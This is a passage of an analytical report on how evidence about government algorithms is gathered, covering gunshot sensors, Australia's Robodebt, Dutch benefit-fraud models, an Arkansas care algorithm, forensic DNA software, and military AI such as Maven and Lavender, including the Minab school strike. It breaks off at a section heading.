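Kinsman and colleagues found no meaningful change in police response times in Detroit, but found that 911 calls about gunshots fell by 42% after the sensors arrived. Two members of the team told BridgeDetroit, a local news site, that this effect disappeared after about a year. Some residents may have stopped calling because they expected the sensors to alert the police. If so, some of the early sensor alerts only replaced information the police would have received from callers.

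Alerts also take officers away from other work, which may make people with other emergencies wait longer. Topper and Ferrazares (2023), in *The Effect of ShotSpotter Technology on Police Response Times*, used Chicago's staggered rollout to study the city's most urgent 911 calls, known as Priority 1. Once a district had the sensors, dispatchers took about a minute longer to send an officer to these calls, and officers arrived nearly two minutes later. The city was sending officers to about 70 ShotSpotter alerts a day.

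An audit of a one-year pilot in Durham, North Carolina, measured how much gunshot sensors added to 911 calls. The audit, led by the economist Philip Cook, counted 1,447 reports of gunfire, of which police confirmed 282, according to the trade publication Smart Cities Dive.

| Who reported the gunfire | All reports | Confirmed shootings | Share confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| ShotSpotter only | 825 | 73 | 9% |
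| Both | 217 | 96 | 44% |
| 911 callers only | 405 | 113 | 28% |

The counts are approximate because they come from the published percentages. The system detected about 73 confirmed shootings in Durham that nobody had called in, and it added 2.3 police trips a day. It missed 40% of the confirmed shootings, though some of the missed ones may have been indoors, where the system does not work. The audit could not determine whether gun violence had fallen, and the city council ended the pilot.

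### Weak comparisons on both sides

Supporters and critics both quote before-and-after figures that cannot show whether a system had an effect. In *Detroit police chief ShotSpotter belongs in our strategy* (Detroit Free Press, 2026), the chief writes that shootings fell by 20% to 75% between 2022 and 2025 in nearly every area covered by ShotSpotter. Shootings also fell in many American cities over those years, and he gives no figures for uncovered parts of Detroit. He adds that officers reached alerts 79 seconds sooner in 2025 than in 2024. Police used ShotSpotter in both years, so this comparison shows that they got faster at answering alerts but doesn't measure what the alerts achieved.

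In May 2026 the University of Chicago Justice Project reported that police had reached Priority 1 calls 4.2 minutes faster since Chicago switched ShotSpotter off. Mayor Johnson cited this as proof that the city had been right, according to City Journal's *A Weak Justification for Dropping ShotSpotter* (2026). The vendor, SoundThinking, rightly objected in *Evaluating Gunshot Detection Technology Impact Requires the Right Measures* that the analysis ignored the seasons, which affect both crime and response times. The reported gain is more than twice the delay that Topper and Ferrazares attributed to the system, so something else probably contributed. Some Chicago districts never had sensors, and comparing them with the others would better show the system's effect.

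### Why some tools helped and others did not

Accuracy does not explain the pattern. The Colorado score was only moderately accurate, but children whose cases came with a score had fewer injuries. Chicago's police claimed their list named most shooting victims, but the evaluation of the earlier list found no protective effect.

What staff could do with the information seems to matter more. The Colorado workers had to make a specific decision within minutes and had a known response available, and the score quickly summarized records that took time to read. Chicago's commanders received names but no settled plan for helping those people. In Shreveport, officers without the forecasts already had a map of recent crimes. A gunshot alert comes after someone has fired, so it can save a victim only if nobody else has called for help and police arrive sooner than they otherwise would.

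Injuries to children already reported to an agency are common enough that a trial of a few thousand children can detect a change, but killings in a single police district are too rare for that. The difference in results between child protection and policing may therefore be partly due to the studies' statistical power rather than the tools.

### What trials leave out

Randomised trials remain rare in government, and even rarer for systems that affect people's benefits. The test of employment recommendations described earlier is an exception, but Amsterdam's live pilot of its fraud model had no randomised comparison group. Money is not always the obstacle. A federal grant of $503,129 paid for the evaluation in Chicago and Kansas City that Piza, Mohler and Carter report in *The Impact of Gunshot Detection Technology on Gun Violence*. Chicago spent about that much on ShotSpotter every three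 weeks, based on the mayor's figure of $9 million a year.

Agencies that take part in these studies may be unusual. The Colorado county was richer than average, and its workers had helped design the tool and welcomed it. It investigated 30% of reports, against about 50% nationally, so its workers had more scope to choose than those in many other places. In Manchester, officers could opt out of the trial. *Shootings, seizures, and speed* (Boehme, Olson and colleagues, 2025) reports that evaluations of gunshot detection have overwhelmingly covered large city departments, which leaves its value to smaller ones unclear.

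Systems and workplaces also change during or after a study. Shreveport's analysts began adding recent arrests and 911 calls to the forecast maps partway through. All of Manchester's patrol shifts got new commanders as the trial began. Draft One ran on GPT-4, which newer models have long since surpassed, so current versions may produce drafts that need less correction. Officers would still have to do the data entry unless Axon automated that too.

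Results can also arrive too late to affect whether the buyer renews. Aurora, Colorado, paid $250,000 for a year of AI review of its body-camera footage. Researchers found that profanity, insults and threats fell by 57% among 220 officers over six months, according to The Denver Post's *Aurora police ended AI review of body cameras*. The city had let the contract lapse months before the findings became public.

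## Court cases and public inquiries

Courts and public inquiries can establish what the officials running a system knew about its faults, which field trials and accuracy tests do not measure. They can compel an agency to hand over emails, drafts and legal advice. They can also question officials under oath and show them their own documents.

Australia's Robodebt is the fullest example of a system examined by courts and a public inquiry. From July 2015 to November 2019, the Department of Human Services used this automated scheme to recover overpaid benefits. The scheme did not use machine learning.

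### How averaging creates a debt

The department took a person's annual income from the tax office, spread it evenly over the year's fortnights, and compared the result with the income the person had reported while on benefits. Michigan's unemployment agency used the same kind of arithmetic on quarterly wages.

Suppose a benefit pays 500 Australian dollars a fortnight, less 50 cents for every dollar earned above $100 in that fortnight (the real rules were more complicated). A woman earns $2,000 a fortnight for half the year, loses her job, and claims the benefit for the other 13 fortnights, correctly reporting no income. Her income for the year is $26,000, an average of $1,000 a fortnight.

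| | Real income | Averaged income |
|---|---|---|
| Income per fortnight while on benefit | $0 | $1,000 |
| Benefit due per fortnight | $500 | $50 |
| Benefit due over 13 fortnights | $6,500 | $650 |
| Benefit paid | $6,500 | $6,500 |
| Apparent debt | $0 | $5,850 |

The department then asked the person to explain the difference, and recorded a debt if it did not accept the explanation. According to APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), the scheme went back to the 2010–11 financial year, so some people needed payslips that were more than five years old. The department collected the money from later benefits, tax refunds and bank accounts.

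Income averaging is reliable only for people who earn the same amount every fortnight. The Conversation's *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense* reports that fewer than 3% of people on youth payments had stable income over a year, as did about 5% of those on the main unemployment benefit. Among people whose income varied, more than 80% had periods when it differed from their average by over $200 a fortnight. These figures come from government data, some of it from before the scheme began, so officials could have predicted the failure without waiting for complaints.

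### What officials knew

The Australian government unlawfully claimed at least $1.763 billion from about 433,000 people and collected about $751 million from 381,000 of them, according to the Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (2026). A royal commission, Australia's most powerful form of public inquiry, examined how this happened. Catherine Holmes, a former chief justice of Queensland, led it from August 2022 to July 2023 on a budget of about $30 million. It gathered 958,000 documents and heard 115 witnesses. The commission and later investigations produced a detailed chronology.

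| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| Late 2014 | Lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which set benefits policy, warned that averaging might not be consistent with the law |
| February 2015 | Scott Morrison, the social services minister, signed a briefing that said the law would have to change, and agreed to develop the plan |
| March 2015 | A draft Cabinet proposal said that no new law was needed and did not mention averaging |
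| 2017 | A senior official misled the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who was investigating the scheme |
| August 2018 | An outside law firm drafted advice that averaging was unlawful, and the department never had it finalised |
| 2019 | The Department of Human Services received advice that the scheme was probably unlawful and continued it for months |

Cabinet quickly approved the scheme, which was expected to provide most of a $1.7 billion saving over five years. Holmes had expected to learn how such an unreliable method became policy. In the preface, published in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023), Holmes wrote of "dishonesty and collusion" to hide the scheme's lack of legal foundation.

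Ordinary oversight had not been enough. The ombudsman, an independent watchdog, examined the scheme in 2017, while it was running, but received a misleading account. Only an inquiry with access to the department's internal documents exposed this.

Individual appeals did not stop the scheme either. A tribunal repeatedly rejected averaging as the basis for a debt, but the department kept using it. When Madeleine Masterton challenged a debt in the Federal Court in 2019, the department dropped it and so avoided a ruling on whether averaging was legal, according to InDaily's *Department ignored legal advice on robodebt* (2022).

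### Two settlements from the same scheme

In June 2021 the Federal Court of Australia approved a class action settlement of $112 million, on top of the refunds the government had already promised. In *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (2021), Justice Murphy called the scheme a massive failure of public administration. He wrote that one should usually choose a "stuff-up" over a conspiracy as the explanation, and he saw little evidence that officials had actually known the scheme was unlawful.

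The royal commission then published thousands of documents, many of which the claimants' lawyers had never seen. Two claimants sought to appeal against the 2021 settlement, arguing that officials had committed misfeasance in public office. This requires proof that an official knew an act was unlawful and would probably cause harm, or was recklessly indifferent to either possibility. Before the appeal was heard, the government agreed to pay up to another $548.5 million, and Justice Beach approved the new settlement in June 2026.

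The 2021 settlement came to about $260 a person after legal costs. The new one sets aside $475 million in compensation. SBS News' *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* (2026) reports that the money will go to about 125,000 registered claimants. That is about $3,500 each after the litigation funder's fee. The payments are larger partly because there are fewer claimants, but the new documents also made the government's position much weaker.

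SBS News reports that Robodebt cost the government more than $2.4 billion. This figure matches the sum of the withdrawn debts and the two settlements, so most of it is money the government had no right to claim. The settlements total $660.5 million, excluding the cost of running the scheme and refunding people.

Compelled evidence was less useful for punishing individuals, because investigators can often make people answer questions only on the condition that the answers are not used to convict them. The royal commission referred Morrison and five senior public servants to the National Anti-Corruption Commission (2026), which began an investigation in April 2025 and drew on thousands of the inquiry's documents. It found that two of the public servants had engaged in serious corrupt conduct, and cleared Morrison and the other three. Canberra Daily's *Revealed* (2026) reports that the anti-corruption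 commission did not refer the two for prosecution because key admissions they made during the investigation were not admissible in a criminal trial.

The courts also never had to establish how many of the 433,000 people had been overpaid. The debts were invalid because the department had no proper evidence for them, though some of those people may have owed something. Robodebt therefore has no error rate comparable to the one Michigan's reviewers produced.

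### The Dutch childcare-benefits inquiry

In the Netherlands, the tax authority wrongly accused thousands of parents of childcare-benefit fraud. A parliamentary committee questioned officials and ministers under oath and published *Ongekend onrecht* ("Unprecedented Injustice") in December 2020. The government resigned the next month.

The tax authority used a self-learning model to score applications for risk, and staff checked those with the highest scores. In July 2020 the Dutch data protection regulator found that the model took into account whether applicants had Dutch nationality, and ruled this discriminatory. The authority also investigated whole groups of parents who used the same childcare agency. Officials assumed, without measuring it, that about 80% of these parents were fraudulent.

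Better risk selection would have put fewer innocent parents under investigation, but the penalties would still have been ruinous. Parents who could not document a small part of their costs often had to repay the whole year's benefit, sometimes tens of thousands of euros. The committee criticised the courts as well as the officials. The country's highest administrative court had upheld this all-or-nothing rule until 2019, so parents who appealed had been losing for years.

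As in Australia, an agency lawyer had given a warning. In March 2017 Sandra Palmen, a legal adviser at the tax authority, wrote in a memo that the authority had acted wrongly in one of the group investigations and should compensate the parents. Managers did not follow her advice, and the memo became public only in 2020.

### A risk model the judges never saw

In February 2020, a Dutch court considered a different system, System Risk Indication (SyRI), which let government bodies combine their records to look for fraud in benefits, taxes and employment. The law allowed them to use 17 categories of data, including people's education, debts and health insurance. The Benefits Intelligence Agency replaced names with codes and ran the data through a risk model. Analysts at a government inspectorate then reviewed the people the model flagged and decided whom to report.

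The government told the court that the model gave points for each risk indicator, with more points for rarer ones, and flagged anyone whose total passed a cut-off. It described this as a simple decision tree. The claimants, several civil-rights organisations and two individuals, called it deep learning and data mining. The government refused to disclose the model or its indicators, arguing that people would change their behaviour to avoid detection.

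The Hague District Court (2020) said it could not tell whether the government's description of SyRI was correct. It accepted for the purposes of the case that SyRI did not use deep learning, but noted that the law would have allowed it. The government had used SyRI only in neighbourhoods it considered problem areas, and the court saw a risk that the model linked fraud to poverty or an immigrant background. Without seeing the indicators, nobody could check whether the safeguards prevented this. Human review did not solve this, because the inspectorate's method for the final selection was also secret. People were not told when the system had reported them, so they could not easily defend themselves.

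The court held that the law was not transparent or verifiable enough to justify the intrusion into private life and therefore breached Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights. The government did not appeal, according to Privacy First, one of the claimants.

The claimants argued that SyRI's projects had found nothing useful, but the judges held that human-rights law did not require the government to prove in advance that the system was effective. They also agreed that fighting fraud was a legitimate reason to use new technology. The judges decided the case without ruling on SyRI's accuracy, but their decision makes secrecy a legal problem, because an agency that refuses to explain its model may be unable to show that its use is proportionate.

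### Cross-examination in Arkansas

Arkansas pays for carers to help disabled people on low incomes with tasks such as bathing, dressing and eating. For about 17 years nurses used their own judgement to decide how many hours each person received. In 2016 the state switched to an algorithm. According to the Supreme Court of Arkansas in *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood* (2017), the algorithm used answers to a 286-question assessment to place each person in one of 23 tiers, which provided between 6 and 81 hours of care a week. Nurses could not move anyone to another tier.

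The state had data showing that by May 2016, care hours had fallen for 47% of the people assessed, risen for 43% and stayed the same for 10%. These totals don't show the size of the cuts, so an auditor who looked only at them might have thought the redistribution reasonable. The seven people who sued in state court had lost 43% of their hours on average. Louella Jones, who has cerebral palsy and multiple sclerosis, went from 40 hours a week to 19. She testified that she had gone without food and had to remain in soiled clothing.

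The software errors came to light in an earlier federal case. Kevin De Liban of Legal Aid of Arkansas asked Brant Fries, the University of Michigan professor whose organisation designed the algorithm, to work out by hand which tier one of the plaintiffs, Ethel Jacobs, belonged in. Fries's answer did not match the state's. The state's lawyer then admitted that the software had used the wrong calculation, and the state promised to restore Jacobs's hours.

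The vendor had installed a version of the algorithm that left out diabetes. Fries later reported that this reduced care for about 19% of the people in the programme. The vendor had also coded cerebral palsy incorrectly, which gave hundreds of people the wrong number of hours of care, mostly too few. The state's appeals process had not caught either problem. Of 196 people who appealed at one stage, nine won, most of them on procedural grounds. In internal emails, officials discussed whether people who had not appealed had given up their right to compensation for an error nobody had told them about.

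Fries did not accept that leaving out diabetes was an error. He pointed out that New York used the same version, and he called the choice between the two versions marginal. The miscoding of cerebral palsy is harder to defend, because the vendor accepted that it was a mistake. Neither point shows whether the correct algorithm gave people the hours they needed, and there was no record to check this against. The nurses' earlier decisions were not a reliable standard either. State officials said these had been open to favouritism, although the plaintiffs said there was no evidence of it.

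The main issue in the state case was public notice. In December 2015 the department had written to people that the programme's name was changing and that they would "continue to receive the same services", without mentioning the algorithm. The Supreme Court of Arkansas upheld a temporary order protecting the plaintiffs, and the trial judge later banned the algorithm until the state adopted it properly. The department responded with an emergency rule, which the judge also blocked (Davis, 2018, *Judge*). It then followed the full procedure, and a new rule took effect in October 2018. The judge lifted the ban, and the Supreme Court dismissed the state's appeal because there was nothing left to decide (*Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood*, 2019).

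Another lawsuit accused the department of improperly cutting the care of people who had appealed against reductions. Arkansas Online's *2nd suit filed over in-home care cuts* describes the plaintiff, a 71-year-old woman with leukaemia whose weekly care hours fell from 33 to 24. In Nebraska, a man with developmental disabilities is suing over a similar algorithm, according to the National Health Law Program's *Bessey v. Nebraska Department of Health and Human Services*.

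### Source code in criminal trials

In criminal cases, defendants can sometimes obtain the code of the software used against them. Crime laboratories use software to interpret samples that contain DNA from several people. It calculates a likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the DNA data would be if the defendant had contributed to the sample than if a stranger had. The ratio depends on how the program treats faint or missing data, although a figure of 1,000 can sound conclusive to a jury.

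New York City's medical examiner built its own program, the Forensic Statistical Tool, and used it in more than 1,300 cases. Courts refused defence requests to see the code until 2016, when federal judge Valerie Caproni ordered its disclosure in Kevin Johnson's case. Nathaniel Adams, an engineer working for the defence, found a function the laboratory had not disclosed, which discarded some of the data under certain conditions. The code became public the next year, after the news organisation ProPublica asked the court to release it.

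Finding an undisclosed function does not prove that any result was wrong. In 2019, Jeanna Matthews and colleagues tested the function's effects on 439 samples from the laboratory's validation study, where the contributors were known. It was triggered in 104 of them, and tended to shift results towards including people whose DNA was not in the sample. The laboratory stood by the program, but had by then replaced it.

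Vendors argue that such validation studies make access to the code unnecessary. When a New Jersey defendant, Corey Pickett, asked for the code of a commercial program called TrueAllele, its maker said that it had about 170,000 lines and that reading it at ten lines an hour would take eight and a half years. An appeals court ordered disclosure anyway in 2021, under conditions to protect trade secrets. The New York case suggests that both validation studies and access to the code are needed. Testing on known samples showed how much the function mattered, but the researchers knew to test for it only because someone had read the code.

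### Who gets to court, and when

Court cases and public inquiries are slow. The royal commission reported eight years after Robodebt began, and the last compensation payments are due by July 2028. The original class action was also hard to finance. Justice Murphy doubted that a commercial funder would have backed it, and it went ahead because the law firm Gordon Legal agreed to be paid only if it won. *Robodebt class action funder goes to appeals court over payout* (Caulfield, 2026) reports that the funder that backed the later appeal is now disputing its share of the settlement.

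Agencies can also end a case before a judge rules on the system, as the Australian department did with Masterton's debt. Michigan paid to settle the lawsuit over its fraud findings. A settlement compensates people but may leave no public finding about how the software went wrong.

Cases that reach court come from people who know they have been harmed. A person in Arkansas whose care fell from 56 hours to 32 noticed immediately, whereas someone who received ten hours too many had no reason to complain. A fraud model that misses most fraud, or a sensor that misses most gunfire, rarely gives anyone grounds to sue. Court records are therefore much better evidence of wrongful accusations and cuts than of cases a system missed.

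## Evidence on military AI

People harmed by a military AI system rarely get to court, because many of them live in a country at war with the one that used it. The records are often secret, and the place where a missile landed may be under enemy control. As a result, there is less evidence about military systems than about police or welfare ones, and a larger share of it comes from anonymous officials.

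Disputes over how to count a military system's successes are older than machine learning. A well-documented one concerns the Patriot, an air-defence missile whose computer followed fixed rules. The US Army used it against Iraq's Scud missiles in the 1991 Gulf War.

### Patriot missiles in the Gulf War

In February 1991 President George H. W. Bush told workers at a Patriot missile factory that Patriots had intercepted 41 of the 42 Scuds they had engaged. An Army general later told Congress that "intercepted" meant only that a Patriot and a Scud had crossed paths in the sky. The Army lowered its claims twice after the war. By April 1992 it claimed success against more than 70% of the Scuds engaged over Saudi Arabia and more than 40% of those engaged over Israel.

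GAO reviewed the Army's evidence in September 1992 and found that most of it was weak.

| What counts as a success | Share of engagements |
|---|---|
| A Patriot and a Scud crossed paths | 98% |
| The Army's claim in April 1992 | More than 70% (Saudi Arabia), more than 40% (Israel) |
| The Army had high confidence that a Patriot destroyed the warhead | About 25% |
| The strongest evidence, such as Scud debris on radar after a Patriot exploded nearby | About 9% |

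In the engagements that account for the difference between 25% and 9%, radar showed a Patriot coming close to the Scud, but there was no evidence of what happened next. The 9% is therefore a minimum, like the 13% of ShotSpotter alerts that New York's officers confirmed as shootings. GAO concluded that nobody had the data to say how well the missile had performed, not that it had failed 91% of the time.

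Theodore Postol and George Lewis of MIT studied television footage of the engagements and concluded that the Patriot had destroyed very few warheads, if any. Supporters of the Patriot replied that news cameras recorded too few frames a second to show what happened. Better data might have settled the argument, but American commanders did not use portable data recorders because they feared the recorders would shut the system down.

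All of these percentages leave out Scuds that the Patriot never engaged. On February 25, 1991, one of them hit a barracks at Dhahran in Saudi Arabia and killed 28 American soldiers. GAO traced the failure to the software. The computer counted time in tenths of a second and stored that fraction with a rounding error, so the clock drifted further the longer the system ran. After about 100 hours it was off by a third of a second. A Scud travels more than half a kilometre in that time, so the system looked for it in the wrong part of the sky and did not fire. Corrected software reached Dhahran the next day.

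### Who examines military systems

Five kinds of source supply most of the public evidence on military AI.

| Source | What it can examine | What the public usually gets |
|---|---|---|
| The Pentagon's inspector general | Internal records, including classified ones | Some reports in full, some with redactions, some only as a title |
| GAO | Agency records and interviews, with limits on intelligence matters | Findings about management, staffing and rules |
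| The Pentagon's operational testing office | Tests of weapons under realistic conditions | An annual report with short public assessments |
| Leaks | Whatever an insider saw | Detailed claims that outsiders can't easily check |
| Investigations of deadly errors | One event in depth | Journalists' findings first, official findings late or never |

Civilian agencies have to publish inventories of the AI they use, but US defence and intelligence agencies do not.

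DoD OIG's *Evaluation of the Effectiveness of the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office* (2024) reviews how the Pentagon manages and buys AI. The published version has some passages removed. In June 2026 the inspector general's office began checking whether officials had acted on its earlier recommendations. The Pentagon has also called itself the Department of War since September 2025, and the announcement appears as Department of War OIG's *Follow-up Evaluation on Artificial Intelligence Recommendations* (2026). It lists five earlier reports. Two are classified and concern language software and the targeting system Maven, both of which intelligence agencies use. The other three concern the management of AI and work on quantum technology.

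### Ten Pentagon AI uses

In October 2026 GAO published a review of "Responsible AI", the Pentagon's name for its approach to making AI safe and trustworthy. The review audited processes and did not measure whether any system was accurate. The Pentagon had reported 378 AI uses by February 2026, and its AI office thought the real number was probably higher.

GAO surveyed ten parts of the department between June and August 2025, asking each about one AI use, such as automatic target recognition. EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026) reports the answers.

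| Question about the selected use | Answers from the ten |
|---|---|
| Will anyone continuously monitor its outputs after deployment? | 7 yes, 3 did not know |
| Has the office identified operational risks? | 6 yes, 4 no |
| Do its requirements match the Responsible AI tenets? | 4 said that none did |
| Has the organisation set up an oversight body, or begun to? | 9 yes |

The tenets are six broad principles that the department adopted in 2021. The answer about requirements may matter most for performance, because testers generally check a military system against its written requirements. If those requirements omit both reliability and human oversight, the system can pass its tests without anyone examining either.

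The three people who did not know about monitoring may have worked on systems that someone else would monitor. Even so, an official who doesn't know whether anyone will check a system's outputs probably isn't receiving the results of such checks. GAO cautioned that the ten cases, which make up less than 3% of the reported uses, cannot show how common these gaps are.

The Pentagon's Responsible AI division had filled 3 of its 10 posts by February 2026, and officials thought it unlikely to fill the rest during a reorganisation. A council where different parts of the Pentagon discuss problems with AI did not meet between late 2024 and August 2025. By April 2026 the Pentagon had not finished 29 of the 64 tasks in its 2022 plan for responsible AI. GAO recommended that it give the council a charter and deal with the staff shortage. The Pentagon agreed, but both recommendations were still open in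 October.

In a separate review of how agencies buy AI, GAO reported that Pentagon officials were not prepared to collect lessons from past purchases because department policy did not require it. Such lessons could include which contract terms on testing had worked. In the January 2026 AI strategy, the defence secretary told the department to measure what new AI adds to its missions. If the department published those measurements, they would be better evidence of performance than anything in the survey.

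### A smaller testing office

Since 1983 the Office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) has independently assessed whether the Pentagon's weapons work. It oversees operational tests, in which troops use a system in conditions close to combat. These tests can reveal faults that a developer's own tests miss.

In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the office to cut its civilian posts from 126 to 30. Of the 126 posts, 106 were filled, according to Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026). Military Times (2026), citing a GAO review, reported that the number had risen to 45 by September 2025. Hegseth projected savings of $300 million a year and said the office had been doing work that was redundant or not required by law.

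The list of programmes that the office oversees shrank from 265 in the 2024 fiscal year to 173 in 2025, after four years when it never fell below 237. The cuts do not account for all of this, because some programmes had finished testing, the Pentagon had cancelled or merged others, and the office decided that some no longer needed its oversight. The workload per person still grew, from about 2.5 programmes for each civilian employee before the cuts to about 3.8 for each of the 45 posts afterwards, counting administrative staff.

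According to GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), remaining staff said they had to assess more programmes, some outside their expertise, and that this raised the risk of troops receiving weapons with undocumented faults. GAO did not identify such a weapon, but one would be hard to find because the office that would normally document the fault had lost staff.

Two of the changes affect AI in particular. The office closed a directorate that handled emerging technologies. It also oversees only 15 of roughly 110 programmes on a Pentagon fast-track route for fielding new capabilities, and staff told GAO that the armed services could use such routes to avoid testing requirements.

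The introduction to the office's latest annual report, DOT&E's *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026), treats AI mainly as something testers must prepare for. In it, the acting director wrote that the Pentagon needs better facilities for testing AI and should measure the workload, fatigue and frustration of the people who use it. The chapters on department-wide and Army programmes cover 38 systems, from the F-35 fighter to a tactical truck. No entry has AI in its title, although some of the weapons may contain it. Maven is not included, perhaps because it was not yet a formal, permanently funded programme. The deputy defence secretary moved to make it one only in March 2026, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026). Every regional command was using Maven by then.

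### Maven's 60%

Project Maven began in 2017 as software for recognising objects in drone video and other imagery. Google left the project in 2018 after its employees objected, and the data company Palantir took over, according to Defense One (2026). The name now also covers the Maven Smart System, Palantir software that combines satellite images, radar and other intelligence, and that staff can use to plan operations, including strikes. Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, reports that the system can also suggest targets and help rank them, and that Anthropic's language model Claude summarises documents for it.

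Critics often quote the figure that Maven's image recognition identifies objects correctly about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts. It comes from a February 2024 Bloomberg article by Katrina Manson about the US Army's XVIII Airborne Corps, which had used Maven in exercises. Maven's rate fell below 30% in snow.

The comparison is informative, but a single percentage cannot show both precision and recall. It also compares the software with people, whereas the army uses them together. A targeting officer told Bloomberg that he could approve up to 80 targets an hour with Maven and 30 without it. That is 45 seconds for each target instead of two minutes. The 60% matters much less if the officer corrects most of the software's errors in that time than if he accepts nearly everything. A test would have to score his final decisions to show how many errors he corrects.

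The figure is also nearly three years old, and image recognition has improved since then, so it is not a reliable measure of the system in late 2026. No newer official figure of the same kind seems to be public. More recent accounts give speed and volume instead. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that US and Israeli forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of their war against Iran, which began on February 28, 2026, and 13,000 in the first month. These numbers are evidence that the military can process targets quickly, but they don't measure how many of the targets it identified correctly.

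The Pentagon may have better evidence. Its inspector general evaluated how the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyses satellite imagery, had integrated Maven. The evaluation was finished on February 10, 2026, 18 days before the start of the war in which the military relied heavily on Maven. The public entry for Department of War OIG's *Joint Evaluation of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency's Integration of Maven* (2026) shows that the report is classified. It contains one recommendation, which is still open and also classified, so readers can't tell whether it concerns accuracy, security, staffing or paperwork.

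### Lavender in Gaza

The best-known accuracy claim about a military AI system comes from a leak about Lavender, a machine-learning system. In April 2024 the journalist Yuval Abraham reported in the Israeli magazines +972 and Local Call that the Israeli army had used Lavender to mark people in Gaza as suspected members of Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad. Six unnamed intelligence officers said that Lavender scored almost everyone in Gaza from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to be a militant, and that at its peak it had marked about 37,000 people.

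According to these officers, intelligence staff checked a random sample of several hundred people Lavender had marked early in the war and found that it was right about 90% of the time. The army then allowed officers to rely on the list. One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each person before approving a strike, mainly to confirm that the target was a man.

The 90% figure is the system's precision, so if it is correct, about 3,700 of the 37,000 people on the list did not belong there. Reviewing the whole list at 20 seconds each would take about 206 hours, or 26 eight-hour shifts. Errors in the ground truth are a larger concern than sampling error, because a random sample of 300 people would give a margin of only three or four percentage points. Staff presumably judged the sample using the army's own intelligence, and where that was wrong, both Lavender and the people checking it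 could have been wrong. The officers also said that commanders changed the score needed to count as a target, and that the system sometimes marked police and civil-defence workers. A lower threshold would normally reduce precision, so a figure from one early sample may not describe later lists.

The Israeli army denied that it uses an AI system that identifies militants or predicts whether a person is one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence and said analysts must check each target independently.

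The Guardian then reported on a February 2023 talk in which the head of data science and AI at Israel's signals-intelligence unit described using machine learning to find new Hamas members during fighting in 2021. The talk is hard to reconcile with the broad wording of the denial. But it took place before the war in Gaza, so it does not confirm the figures of 37,000, 90% or 20 seconds, which rest on the officers' accounts. The army has not published the sample, the scoring method or any error rate of its own.

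### The school in Minab

On the first day of the war against Iran, at least one American missile struck Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in the southern town of Minab during morning lessons. Counts of the dead range from just over 150 to 182, most of them children. Iranian state media gave the highest count, 168 children and 14 adults.

On March 11 The New York Times reported that a preliminary military inquiry had found the United States at fault and that outdated target data might have caused the strike. Officials confirmed the preliminary finding to The Washington Post (2026). The school building had once been part of an Iranian Revolutionary Guard naval base, and the base was a lawful target. The building was walled off from the base between 2013 and 2016, according to an Amnesty International analysis of satellite images cited by Air Force Times. Just Security's *When Intelligence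 Fails* recounts that the Defense Intelligence Agency's records still listed the building as part of the base. Officers at Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, reportedly used those records to set the coordinates without checking whether the records were current.

Later reports suggest that parts of the military had the information needed to prevent the strike. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* summarises a Los Angeles Times article reporting that an analyst noticed the changes at the site in 2019. The analyst recorded them in a tool that had no link to the official target database, which dates from the 1980s and depends heavily on manual entry. Cohen's *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* reports that, according to CNN's sources, commanders in a hurry to supply targets bypassed database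 warnings that intelligence on possible targets in Iran was badly out of date. Most of this comes from people speaking anonymously about an unpublished inquiry, but public satellite images support the main point that the building had visibly become a school years earlier.

### What is known about AI's role

Klare (2026) reports in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* that senior officials have said Maven helped identify priority targets in Iran. That does not establish that Maven had any part in choosing the school. Accounts of its role have changed over the year.

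| When | Source | What it reported about AI |
|---|---|---|
| March 11 | The New York Times (2026) | Investigators were examining whether AI or other software was to blame |
| March | Just Security | Officials thought an AI error unlikely |
| March 18 | Albergotti | Human analysts had missed the changes, and AI was not to blame |
| September | Bloomberg | Officials on the inquiry counted over-reliance on Maven among several failures |
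| November | O'Connor | Former officials said AI systems had largely worked as programmed, and people may not have kept up |

These accounts are compatible. The site was probably on a list of fixed targets that analysts had compiled over many years, as Albergotti's military sources explained, so the military did not need AI to find it. The same kind of mistake happened long before Maven, when the United States bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999, reportedly after relying on an outdated map.

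AI could still have contributed. Just Security raises the possibility that Maven took in the old label and passed it on, which would have made the error look like a new finding. Nobody has published evidence for or against this.

*Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026) summarises a Bloomberg investigation of September 2026. Its headline goes further than the findings, since the officials named several causes and the Pentagon has made no statement blaming AI. The officials said that Maven had condensed hours of work on target lists into minutes, and that some Central Command staff had expected it to flag outdated or inconsistent intelligence about Minab, but it did not.

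Palantir replied that it is not responsible for the underlying data or for identifying gaps in intelligence, and that there was no evidence its software was at fault. But after the strike, it added a function to Maven that re-examines the intelligence behind a target and flags inconsistencies that people have missed. If both accounts are right, staff were relying on a check that the software did not perform. The software could then have worked as designed and still made the mistake more likely, because people checked less carefully than they would have without it. An automatic warning might not have saved the school, though, if commanders were already ignoring warnings about old data.

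The Pentagon had also cut the staff responsible for protecting civilians. Central Command's team had shrunk from ten people to one, according to the same investigation, and no such specialist reviewed the Minab site. More than 1,000 targets were struck in 24 hours, and one person reviewing them at that pace would have had under a minute and a half for each.

The strike does not give an error rate for Maven or for the campaign. Outsiders learned of this mistake because many children died and there were videos, missile fragments and satellite images to examine, so one known mistake among 13,000 targets does not show that mistakes were rare. This is the selective-labels problem again, and only checks on a random sample of the places struck would give a rate.

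### The unpublished inquiry

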